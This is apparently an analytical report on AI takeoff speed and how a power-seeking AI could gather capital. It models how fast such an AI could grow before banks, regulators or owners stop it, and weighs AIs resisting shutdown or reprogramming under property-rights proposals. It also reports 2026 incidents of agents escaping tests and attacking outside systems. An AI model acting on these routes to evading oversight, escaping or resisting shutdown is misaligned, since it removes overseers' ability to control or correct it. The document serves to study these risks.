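A fellow researcher objected that even a new method would start with a weaker version, which companies could combine with language models and run on their existing data centres. He pointed out that language models have a fairly simple core too, which someone could explain in about thirty pages, yet they took years of research to reach their present level. If the first version needed a thousand times as much computation as the brain, developers would need time to improve it or to build more chips.

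Go programs provide some evidence for both sides. One version of AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against itself, rose from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to above the best in roughly 25 hours of training. But the field took years to pass through the human range. A single training run can therefore be very fast even if the research behind it is slow. Byrnes's estimate of 0 to 30 person-years is an informed guess, and he offers no calculation that would rule out several hundred.

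Even if Byrnes is right, the AI's capital would not automatically grow as fast as its abilities, because the AI would still have to wait for deliveries and construction. The quickest way around those delays would be to gain control of existing companies, computers and factories.

### Losing control before growth shows

When an AI takes control of existing assets, such as a $10 billion fund, it has more resources to direct, but world output doesn't increase. Output statistics are therefore a poor measure of how much one AI controls.

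Kokotajlo makes a broader version of this argument. He thinks the important date is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to prevent a disaster. AI could cause that loss before it raises growth, because the two may need different abilities and involve different delays. A company might take years to put a new invention into factories around the world. An AI seeking power might need much less time, because it would only have to disable or win over those who could stop it. He accepts that growth could come first, but thinks the two are too weakly linked for growth to be a good warning sign.

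He supports this with the history of European empires. By 1700 Europeans ruled much of the Americas and controlled the oceans, but growth in world output didn't pick up much until around 1850. Anyone watching world output alone would have missed one of the largest transfers of power in history. This history shows that power can shift before growth speeds up, but it doesn't show how often that happens, and the conquests took about two centuries and did not depend on AI.

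Output is also hard to measure when some prices fall very fast. Suppose AI makes half of what people buy ten times cheaper and leaves the other half unchanged. The cost of buying everything falls by 45%, so output measured by a fixed basket of goods rises 1.8-fold. If the same half became ten thousand times cheaper, measured output would only about double. New technology can even lower output at first. The economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt point out that steam engines and electricity forced businesses into costly reorganisation before they brought benefits.

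Christiano still expects growth to speed up before the point of no return. His reason, according to Kokotajlo, is that companies can turn AI into products much faster than they could with earlier technologies. A system could then spend months or years speeding up the economy before a much better one replaced it.

Anthropic's sales support the first part of this argument, since most of its revenue comes from models less than six months old. But such fast turnover also leaves customers little time to reorganise around a model before its successor arrives. Christiano's answer is therefore stronger for software and other work that customers can hand over quickly than for factories and hospitals.

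The forecaster Ajeya Cotra suggests instead measuring progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials and robots. The measure could be how many years of progress at the old pace happen in each calendar year. On the fast view she describes, AI would first become vastly more capable while physical technology hardly changed, and would then produce centuries' worth of inventions within months or less. On the slow view, AI could not improve that far without automating the physical production of chips and machines, so the change would be visible earlier.

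### What the figures of late 2026 can decide

World output is growing at its usual pace. Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026) reports that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, forecast growth of 3.2% for 2026 and 3.3% for each of the next two years. After growth of 3.5% in 2025, the International Monetary Fund expected 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* (2026).

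These figures limit how soon a slow takeoff could lead to yearly doublings. Suppose world output began its first one-year doubling in January 2029. For the takeoff to count as slow, output would have to double between the start of 2025 and the end of 2028. Growth in 2025 and 2026 totals less than 7%, so output would have to grow by about 87% over 2027 and 2028. The OECD forecasts 6.7% for those two years. Anyone who expects AI to be doubling world output every year by 2029 is therefore almost certainly predicting a fast takeoff.

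AI contributes to current growth mainly through investment. Building a data centre adds to output whether or not the AI inside ever does useful work. Mint's *IMF raises India's growth forecast for FY27 and FY28* (2026) reports the IMF's warning that this spending has come before widespread productivity gains, and that companies could cut it sharply if the results disappoint. The benefits are also concentrated. Mint gives a growth forecast of 10.7% for Taiwan, which would double its economy in under seven years if it lasted. Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026) adds that the AI boom is widening the gap between countries. Rapid growth in a few chip-making economies could continue for some time without making much difference to the world total.

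The OECD's chief economist says in The Straits Times' *OECD hikes global growth outlook despite energy shock* (2026) that fewer than 10% of people use AI for work every day, and that most firms using it have not reorganised around it. The OECD estimates that wider and more intensive use could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth. Christiano could read this as the start of a long rise, while Yudkowsky could read it as evidence that weaker AI changes little.

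Even if a slow takeoff were coming, it would barely show in world growth yet. Anthropic and OpenAI together have annualised revenue of about $130 billion, or 0.1% of world output. If this roughly measures AI output, and AI output triples every year, it would add about 0.2 percentage points to world growth in the first year, 0.7 in the second, 2 in the third, 6 in the fourth and 16 in the fifth. The first year's addition is smaller than the 0.3 points by which the OECD raised its 2026 growth forecast between September and December. The first one-year doubling of world output would begin after a little over six years. If AI output instead grew tenfold a year, as Anthropic's revenue recently has, that doubling would begin after about two years, and growth would look unusual only in the second.

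AI revenue may be better evidence about takeoff speed than world growth is. Christiano proposed using it this way when large AI models earned about $1 billion a year. He took the fast view to mean that yearly AI revenue just before explosive growth could be anything from $10 million to $10 trillion, with each tenfold step equally likely. Revenue has now reached $130 billion, about two thirds of the way through those steps, without explosive growth. Someone who began with a 30% chance of a fast takeoff should now put it at about 12%.

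Byrnes rejects the calculation because his theory makes no prediction about how much language models will earn. He expects a different kind of AI to cause the takeoff, so the success of language models would be weak evidence about it. This is a fair defence of his own theory, but revenue of $130 billion is evidence against the view that AI would remain commercially unimportant until the end. If language models transformed the economy before his new kind of AI arrived, that would be evidence against Byrnes's theory too.

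Forecasts of when AI will match human abilities don't settle the question either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models and checked by people, finds that prediction markets and models based on computing trends give central estimates in the 2030s. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. This 69-year gap is weak evidence about the speed of takeoff. It would imply that AI spreads very slowly through the economy, but rewording a question about the same ability can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

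A year of 10% world growth clearly caused by AI would be much better evidence. Christiano said in 2021 that he thought such a year was very likely before any catastrophe, and Yudkowsky agreed that it would look like the start of Christiano's scenario. Not having seen one is weaker evidence, because both expect ordinary growth for a while. Sarma and colleagues recommend tracking the share of AI research that AI systems do themselves, and suggest that planners reconsider their assumptions if it passes 50%. That share could rise years before world output does, but AI companies are best placed to measure it and may not want to publish it.

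## How scrutiny by banks, regulators and the public slows growth

An AI that builds up capital in ordinary markets depends on other people's cooperation. A bank must hold its money, a tax office will claim part of its profits, and a regulator may have to approve a large purchase. Some of these checks apply from the start, while others begin only after its capital has doubled several times.

### Where the rules begin

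American banks must verify the identity of everyone who opens an account, however little they deposit. When a company opens one, the bank must generally also identify a person who controls the company and anyone who owns at least 25% of it. Sanctions bar American firms from paying any amount to anyone on the Treasury's list of blocked people and companies. A business that takes deposits or moves other people's money needs a licence before it serves its first customer.

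Tax also slows growth from early on. The US federal tax on company profits is 21%, which leaves 79% to reinvest. At a return of 10% a month, the tax lengthens a company's doubling time from 7.3 months to 9.1. The effect is often smaller, because the law lets companies deduct the full cost of most new equipment in the year they buy it. A company that spent all its profits on chips might owe very little while it kept growing.

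Other American rules begin at a threshold.

| Rule | Where it begins | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Cash reports | More than $10,000 in cash in a day | The bank reports it to the Treasury |
| Lists of holdings | Control over $100 million of listed American shares | The manager files a list every quarter |
| Large stakes | More than 5% of a listed company's voting shares | The holder files a public notice, in many cases within five business days |
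| Merger control | Deals worth more than $133.9 million in 2026, with exceptions | Both sides notify the government and usually wait 30 days |

An AI that started with $1 million would reach the $100 million threshold after six or seven doublings, when it would still be 13 doublings short of $1 trillion. It could make its first reportable acquisition soon after passing the threshold. Regulators would therefore learn about a large investor fairly early, but most of these rules only require disclosure. The 30-day wait for mergers does delay the buyer. That matters little if the buyer's capital doubles every year, but a buyer whose capital doubles every month could otherwise have doubled the money it set aside for the deal during the wait.

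The European Union's main merger test applies when the companies have combined worldwide sales above €5 billion and at least two of them each sell more than €250 million in the EU. American monopoly law has no dollar threshold, but it forbids certain conduct rather than size itself. A company can therefore grow very large without breaking it.

### Who owns what an AI earns

The identity check is the hardest of these rules to meet for an AI with no company behind it, because an AI generally has no legal identity to verify. Salib and Goldstein (2026) explain in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that the law treats AI systems as the property of the companies that make them. An AI cannot make an enforceable contract, and its owner may take whatever it earns, even after promising it a share. A person or company therefore holds title to everything an AI controls and can withdraw that control if they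 notice a reason to.

Some people claimed in 2026 that an AI agent called Manfred had got around this by forming a company in Ohio. The website Rentier Digital reports that the company exists, but that a person named Conder signed as its guarantor and is liable if it breaks a contract or harms someone. Rentier Digital is a weak source, and a filing in Ohio's company register would be much better evidence. Even a genuine filing would show only that an agent can complete the paperwork, not that the agent owns the company. Rentier Digital also reports that Ohio is working on a law to stop AI systems from becoming legal persons.

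Meow's *Form Your LLC in Claude*, a vendor's account of its own service, describes Claude filing the papers for a Delaware company and applying for its tax number. A person first had to supply a Social Security number, a driving licence and a selfie.

Legal scholars have argued for years that software could run a company under existing law. *Human Indignity* (2018) warns that such software could in effect use the company's rights to own property, sign contracts and perhaps pay for political campaigns. The software would then control capital in practice, but the company would still legally own it, and a state can dissolve a company.

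### Should an AI be able to own property?

Salib and Goldstein think it is dangerous to leave AIs without property. If an AI's goals only partly match its owner's, the owner has good reason to shut it down or reprogram it, the AI has good reason to resist, and each side may do best by striking first. They illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 3,000 points if both stay peaceful and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side scores higher by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with fewer points than if neither had.

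Salib and Goldstein propose many small contracts rather than a contract not to attack, which would not help because the loser would have no court left to sue in. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing power, and a court could enforce that contract. If each trade is worth 3 points to each side, each will have earned more than 5,000 points after 1,667 trades, which makes peace more profitable than attack. To make such trades, AIs would need the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies do.

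The result depends on both sides expecting to trade for a long time. If each trade had more than a 0.06% chance of being the last, the expected gain from trading would fall below 5,000 points. Larger trades would make that threshold easier to reach, but an AI whose power doubles every few months might not expect to need its partners for long.

These rights would probably speed up the growth of an AI's resources, because its owner could no longer take the profits. For safety, Salib and Goldstein would withhold some other rights, including an AI's rights to copy itself, improve itself and keep its activities private. Such an AI could save and invest, but it would have no right to spend its earnings on making more copies of itself. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* argues that contract and property rights would help AI workers make people much richer.

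One objection is that capable AIs would soon own nearly everything. Salib and Goldstein reply that even an AI that is better than people at every task might pay them for some work, because doing that work itself would take computing power from something more valuable. They accept that the rights would do little good if AIs no longer gained by paying people. Their reply also doesn't fully answer the objection, because people could gain from every trade while their share of the world's capital shrank towards zero.

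Other critics fear that giving AIs rights would make it harder to switch off a dangerous one. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, name Yoshua Bengio, Yuval Harari, Mustafa Suleyman and Max Tegmark among them. Alexander and Simon answer that company-style rights pose no such problem, since the state can dissolve any company it creates. If the law instead recognised some future AI as a person, as it does humans, the state could still suspend it and keep its data, much as it can quarantine someone who is ill. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify. A suspension, while it lasted, would stop the AI's growth as completely as deletion. Alexander and Simon do not think today's language models qualify for such rights.

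*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that an AI should own its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and the computing power it needs to exist, and that nobody should be able to take them away. Computers are also productive capital, so where the law drew the line between the chips an AI needs to exist and the chips it uses to grow would matter a great deal.

Letting AIs own property raises practical problems even for people who like the idea. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) points out that one running copy of a model can use servers in several states or countries, so a court might struggle to decide which AI owns what. In the AXRP interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), the host asks whether companies could profitably make AIs that have rights. If they could not keep what an AI earned, they would have less reason to spend billions on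 training it.

### The chance of being stopped

For now, an owner, a bank or a court can end an AI's growth altogether. Suppose that each month there is the same chance h that someone stops the AI for good. Its chance of completing n doublings of D months each is

(1 − h)^(n·D)

If h is 10% a month, an AI that doubles its resources every month has a 0.9^10, or 35%, chance of completing ten doublings. If each doubling takes six months, the chance falls to 0.9^60, or 0.2%, only because the AI is exposed to the risk for 60 months instead of 10.

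If scrutiny gives an AI a 10% chance each month of losing all its capital, the AI has an even chance of lasting 6.6 months. If its capital doubles in less than 6.6 months, the average capital of many such AIs rises, even though most of them eventually lose everything. For example, if capital doubles every month, after ten months 35% of the AIs have 1,024 times their starting capital and the rest have nothing, so the average is 357 times the starting capital.

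A constant risk is unrealistic because rapid growth attracts attention. Banks look into sudden changes in an account, and journalists write about companies that grow tenfold in a year. Suppose instead that the monthly risk rises with the square of the growth rate, and that it is 1% for an AI that doubles every six months.

| Doubling time | Ten doublings at a constant 10% a month | Monthly risk if it rises with speed | Ten doublings at that risk |
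|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 35% | 36% | 1% |
| 3 months | 4% | 4% | 29% |
| 6 months | 0.2% | 1% | 55% |

The slowest-growing AI does best if the risk from scrutiny rises more than in proportion to the growth rate, because each doubling of its resources then carries less risk at a lower speed. If the risk rose only in proportion, each doubling would carry about the same risk at any speed, and growing faster would make almost no difference to safety. The safest speed therefore depends on how steeply scrutiny increases with growth, which nobody has measured.

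If larger firms face more scrutiny, an AI that grows faster is more likely to reach a given size but less likely to still be operating on a given date. Suppose the risk of being shut down is 2% a month during the first five doublings and 20% a month during the next five. An AI that doubles every month has a 30% chance of completing all ten. One that doubles every six months has less than a 0.1% chance, because it spends 30 months at the sizes where the risk is 20%. After ten months, however, the slower AI has an 82% chance of still operating because it is still small, compared with 30% for the faster one.

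If an AI's resources doubled every month, they would grow 4,096-fold between two yearly audits, so a check triggered by unusual growth would be far more useful than one done on a fixed schedule.

A temporary stop costs an AI much less than a permanent one. If its resources double every three months, a two-week stop leaves it with about 10% less than it would have had.

### Standard Oil, Ant Group and FTX

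Human companies have often grown enormously before anyone stopped them.

| Company | Beginning | Decisive check | Time before the check | Size by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | 1870, with $1 million of share capital | Supreme Court orders a break-up, 15 May 1911 | 41 years | About two thirds of American oil refining |
| Ant Group | 2004, as the payment service Alipay | Shanghai's stock exchange halts the share sale, 3 November 2020 | 16 years | About $313 billion |
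| FTX | May 2019 | Bankruptcy, 11 November 2022 | 3.5 years | $32 billion at its last funding round |

Standard Oil's owners put its capital at $70 million when they reorganised it as a trust in 1882. Its capital had doubled about six times in 12 years, partly because it absorbed rivals, and America had no federal law against monopolies until 1890. The government sued under that law in 1906 and took four and a half years to win. The court's order ended central control of the business by splitting it into 34 parts, but John D. Rockefeller kept his shares in them. By the usual estimates, his fortune then tripled in two years, from $300 million to $900 million.

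Chinese regulators acted much faster. On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma, Ant's founder, publicly criticised the country's financial rules. Ten days later, two days before trading was due to start, the Shanghai stock exchange suspended Ant's initial share sale, which would have raised more than $34 billion, the most in history. In 2023 Ma gave up control, regulators fined the company and its subsidiaries about $1 billion, and Ant offered to buy back shares at a price that valued it at about $79 billion. That was about a quarter of its value in the planned sale, a loss of two doublings.

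FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed before any regulator intervened. On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that a sister company's assets were largely a token FTX had created. A rival exchange announced that it would sell its holding of the token, customers tried to withdraw billions of dollars, and FTX went bankrupt nine days after the article. About $8 billion of customers' money was missing. A court later sentenced FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, to 25 years in prison.

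All three checks came late, but two worked within days once they began. The American government had to prove its case in court, whereas the Shanghai exchange could refuse permission and FTX's customers could ask for their money back. An AI that relies on deposits, licences or rented computers would be exposed to the faster kind of check. These cases are a biased sample because they exclude companies that nobody stopped.

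### Scrutiny of AI companies in 2026

AI companies came under much closer scrutiny in 2026 after their systems broke into other people's computers. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cites the attack and a forthcoming model's hacking ability as reasons to slow down. The company paused part of its training for two weeks.

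In September another OpenAI model got onto the internet during training. The company stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. It now keeps frontier models offline during training, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI says it has also fixed weaknesses that METR and Redwood Research found in its safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two groups had not verified the fixes.

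Anthropic, whose models had attacked three organisations during tests, also halted some hacking tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that on 30 November the leaders of both companies cited their voluntary pauses when they asked for tighter rules.

The pauses were too short to slow growth much. OpenAI's spending on computing doubles about every seven and a half months, so even a complete halt of 11 days would have left it only about 3% behind. The company kept selling its existing models during the pauses.

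The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), America's consumer protection agency, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, according to NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*. It concerns risks to consumers, whereas a 2024 inquiry examined whether the companies' deals with cloud providers harmed competition (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). The agency had not said whether it had found any violation.

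In October the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about security incidents, safeguards and marketing. Eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI the day before, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the FTC ordered Anthropic executives to testify on 26 October, the same day the company was pitching its shares to investors. Anthropic went on to raise a record $81 billion. Unlike the Shanghai exchange in Ant's case, the FTC had not tried to stop the sale.

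European regulators may go further. The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, a Greek report citing Bloomberg's unnamed sources. The Commission says only that it has asked for information and is assessing the answers. It can fine AI developers up to 3% of their annual sales.

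The penalty is small for a company growing as fast as Anthropic, because the law bases it on the previous year's sales. A fine in 2026 could not have exceeded about $138 million, or 3% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. The company took in more than that every day in the third quarter. The Commission can also order a model off the market, which would matter far more.

The White House has so far relied on promises. On 29 September six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the government was considering giving it legal force. On 3 December the companies agreed on dates for carrying it out, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They are to form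 an internal monitoring team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have a board committee review compliance by then.

The auditors may be a weak point. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the accord's loophole "giant" and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells AI assessments and could gain from stricter requirements, but the question is reasonable when companies choose and pay their auditors. The accord also concerns how models behave and sets no limit on how much money an AI may direct.

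### Can institutions act in time?

The record partly supports the view that institutions move too slowly. The first board reviews are due four months after the signing of the accord. At the pace of its latest quarter, Anthropic's revenue would grow by about two thirds in that time. Legal change is even slower, and an AI that doubled its capital every month could grow its capital a millionfold while a court heard one large case.

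Stopping an AI rarely requires a new law or a long trial. OpenAI halted its own training without either. A bank can freeze an account within a day, and a cloud company can cut off rented computers just as quickly. Much of an AI's wealth would consist of deposits, shares and contracts, which have value only while other people honour them, however fast that wealth grows.

The people able to stop an AI might choose not to. A cloud company loses almost nothing by cutting off an unknown agent with a few thousand dollars. But a major AI company like Anthropic has promised to spend about $900 billion, mostly on computing, so its suppliers would lose enormous sums if they cut it off, and its shareholders would lose even more. An AI that earned large profits inside such a company might keep its position because everyone able to remove it was getting richer.

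Dependence on banks, suppliers and courts is a strong check on a small AI acting alone, but probably a weaker one on an AI that a large company relies on. The check would weaken further if the AI had a government's protection or controlled its own power stations and chip factories. It is also less effective against an AI willing to break the law. The attack on Hugging Face showed that agents can already use other people's computers without permission, and OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own agents until a week after it had ended.

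## How rival AI systems change the outcome

Even if no bank or regulator stops an AI, it still has to compete with other AI systems. Their owners sell similar work, which lowers the price the AI can charge and slows its growth. These owners also reinvest their profits, so the AI's capital can double every year while its share of the world's resources shrinks.

When rivals push prices down, profit falls by a larger proportion than price does, because costs stay the same. If a copy costs $100 a day to operate and its revenue falls from $200 to $150 a day, its profit halves, so a fleet of such copies takes twice as long to double. In Andon Labs' vending simulation, Claude Opus 5 made less money when it had to compete with other models, which is weak evidence of this effect.

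Competition also affects who profits from a new technology. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson imagines American AI teaching German workers to build robots in existing German factories. If only one American company sells this help, it can charge a monopoly price and take most of the gain. If several compete, the German firms may keep most of the gain, leaving the AI companies less to reinvest.

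### How fast a share grows

Write K for the AI's resources and W for everyone else's. If K grows at rate g and W at rate h, then

K/W = (K0/W0)·exp((g − h)·t)

The ratio of the AI's resources to everyone else's therefore grows at the difference between the two growth rates. In terms of doubling times,

doubling time of the ratio = 1 / (1/D_own − 1/D_rest)

An AI with 0.01% of all resources has $1 for every $9,999 held by others. To reach half of the total, the ratio of its resources to everyone else's must double about 13.3 times (log2 of 9,999). The table assumes that the AI's own resources double every six months.

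| Everyone else's resources double in | The ratio doubles in | Time from 0.01% to half |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 6.1 months | 7 years |
| 1 year | 12 months | 13 years |
| 7 months | 3.5 years | 47 years |
| 6 months | never | never |

The growth rate in the first row is close to that of today's world economy, and the rate in the third matches the growth of the world's AI computing capacity. If the world's capacity kept growing at that rate, an AI that doubled its computing power every six months would have a million times as much after ten years, but its share of the world's total would have grown only about sevenfold.

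When the two growth rates are this close, a small loss of profit causes a long delay. If competition lengthens the AI's doubling time from 6 months to 6.5 while everyone else's stays at 7, the time the AI takes to reach half of the total rises from 47 years to about 100.

The growth rate of everyone else's combined resources rises over time, because the fastest-growing rivals make up more and more of that total. Suppose two AIs each start with 0.01% of all resources and double their holdings every six months, while all other resources double every 25 years. Each AI's share approaches half but can't exceed it.

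### Kokotajlo's case for a lead of months

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that even in a gradual takeoff, one AI project could pull far enough ahead to dominate the world. He assumed that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster, with many projects making progress at once. Even then, he put the chance of one project gaining such a lead at 30% or more.

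He thinks that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the entire world of 30 years earlier. For example, he guesses that Germany in 1939 would have had a 90% chance of beating the whole world of 1910. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. If a 30-year lead was enough then, a lead of four months to three years should be enough when progress is 10 to 100 times faster.

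Kokotajlo uses a simple model to show how a project can lead its rivals while making only a tenth of the world's discoveries. He offers it in reply to the common objection that no project could get that far ahead without making more discoveries than the rest of the world combined. In the model, projects can publish their discoveries or keep them secret. Suppose the world makes 100 discoveries a year, and one project makes ten of them and keeps them secret while all the others publish theirs. After a year, that project can use 100 discoveries and everyone else can use 90.

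The leading AI project must also keep its secrets. Kokotajlo expects leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, because people would still be working in ordinary companies and governments. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still needed four more years to build its first bomb. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology from spreading abroad, but he argues that a whole economy is much leakier than one AI project.

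The history is suggestive, though nobody can check who would win a war between the forces of 1939 and those of 1910, and Kokotajlo says he is no historian. He also expected a leading project to live on investors' money for about five years while keeping its innovations to itself. That assumption looks weaker now than it did in 2019. Investors have since supplied vast sums, but Anthropic earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old. A company in that position would lose most of its sales if it stopped releasing its best work.

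### The step he withdrew

Kokotajlo later found that he had made a more basic mistake, confusing a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. He explained this in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage).

Suppose a project has 300 secret ideas and its rivals gain 100 new ideas a year. The rivals need three years to reach the project's current position, so the project has a three-year lead. If progress then speeds up tenfold, the rivals gain 1,000 ideas a year and can cover the same gap in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the project would need 3,000 secret ideas.

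Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. If every project keeps all its ideas secret, the distance between the cars grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research instead, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The leader's advantage in distance still grows slightly, but its advantage in seconds shrinks a lot.

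He concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the 20th century. He still thinks short leads are fairly common and could be decisive when progress is fast. The correction also matters less if one project does much of the research. If a single company did 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, he thinks that would probably be enough.

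Others still expect a lead of months to be decisive. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argues that in a rapid intelligence explosion a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI. His argument is compatible with Kokotajlo's correction if nearly all the progress happens inside one laboratory and stays there. If competitors can use most of the same discoveries, the lead of a few months shrinks as well.

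### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Davidson applies similar reasoning to whole economies. When countries grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative sizes never change. He expects growth to become superexponential once AI can do both mental and physical work, because output could then buy more labour. He uses the curve

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k·Y0·t)

where Y is a country's output, Y0 is its starting output and k is a constant. On this curve the growth rate rises in proportion to output, so the larger country grows faster.

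A larger country is simply further along the same curve. If it starts with 50% more output and both countries grow by 3% a year, it is about 14 years ahead. It stays 14 years ahead as growth speeds up, but those years contain more and more doublings. With a lead of L and a doubling time of D,

leader's output / follower's output ≈ 2^(L/D)

Once output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead equals seven doublings. The leader then produces 128 times as much as the follower, or over 99% of their combined output. It could dominate the world economy without attacking anyone.

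Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade freely grow more like one large economy. America produces about 25% of world output, so the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or trading bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks America could pass half through AI. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and if America's output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, its share would rise to about 70%. But Britain went from about 1% to 8% over four centuries, which is poor evidence that a country can go from 25% to 70%.

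By Davidson's figures, America and its allies (the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia) already produce 50.5% of world output. Losing Canada alone would put them below half.

No country makes everything it needs. The most advanced chips, for example, require machines from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. Recovering would take 1.6 doublings, or 19 months if output doubled every year. A leading country might accept this loss for lasting dominance, or avoid much of it by cutting its ties gradually. But in this example every country loses the same proportion of its output. If a country with 60% of world output lost two thirds of its production and the others lost nothing, its share of world output would fall to 33%.

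Members of a winning bloc might also worry that a majority of the bloc will later outgrow the rest. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and a single country's government could stop part of the country from breaking away.

### Technological diffusion

Davidson takes copying more seriously than any other objection. Followers can copy technology that the leader had to discover. Japan and China grew much faster than America for long periods of the 20th century by adopting technology that already existed. In AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. Davidson thinks OpenAI made similar systems much easier to build just by announcing its o1 model with a graph showing that longer computation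 improved its answers.

Selling a product helps rivals copy it. They can train their own models on the answers of any AI they can pay to use, and take apart any robot they can buy. But refusing to sell is expensive, because AI would be most valuable when combined with factories, workers and raw materials, most of which are outside whichever country leads. Davidson therefore expects most manufacturing after human-level AI to happen outside America, even if America has a large lead. The first robots that build more robots would then be spread around the world.

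Whether followers could keep up with faster invention by copying depends on how good their AI is. Without AI, their engineers would work out a foreign robot's design at human speed, and the leader might replace the robot before they finished. AI only slightly worse than the leader's should speed up copying nearly as much as the leader's AI speeds up invention, and copiers also start with a finished product to study.

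Davidson tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only if it tried hard to stop its technology from spreading. The government would have to block many sales its own companies wanted to make, and the country would be poorer for a time. He thinks the most likely case is a group of democracies that extends today's export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. Another possible case is a small group that seizes power in a coup and uses obedient AI to run the economy.

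If followers kept copying the leader, its advantage would disappear when technology reached its limits and the leader stopped growing. Davidson points out that the leader could prevent this by claiming resources in space while it was still ahead. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90% of world output that claimed 90% of the resources in space would keep its share even after others had learned everything it knew.

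### How long leads last in 2026

The best measurements of leads between AI developers use the ECI, which combines scores on many tests. GPT-4 led for 352 days from its release in March 2023. Since then, Epoch AI has counted 17 leading models up to June 2026, and the median model led for about seven weeks.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* takes this as a sign of much fiercer competition. However, a new leading model often comes from the same company as the old one, so companies keep the lead much longer than individual models do. OpenAI's o1-mini and o1 together led for 194 days from September 2024, and its o3, o3-pro and GPT-5 led for nearly six months from April 2025. Epoch AI also counts any increase in score, however small, as a change of leader, so some changes may be noise.

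Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not far behind the best closed models. Epoch AI found that the best open models trailed by an average of four months between January and May 2026, compared with three months in the period up to October 2025. This measure is generous because it counts an open model as having caught up if there is at least a 5% chance that it is better. If the open model must have the higher score, the gap is six months. The average difference was 8 ECI points, or about seven months of progress at Epoch AI's estimated frontier rate of 14 points a year. The true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies do not release all their best models.

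Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues from Stanford University's figures that such leads shrink quickly. The best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. Lags in months are better evidence than the MMLU comparison, which makes the convergence look greater than it was because the best models were already close to the maximum useful score.

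The formula for the leader's advantage shows what these gaps could be worth if resources followed the same path as ability.

| Lead | Resources double every year | Every 3 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks (typical leading model) | 1.1 times as much | 1.5 times | 3 times |
| 4 months (closed over open models) | 1.3 times | 2.5 times | 16 times |
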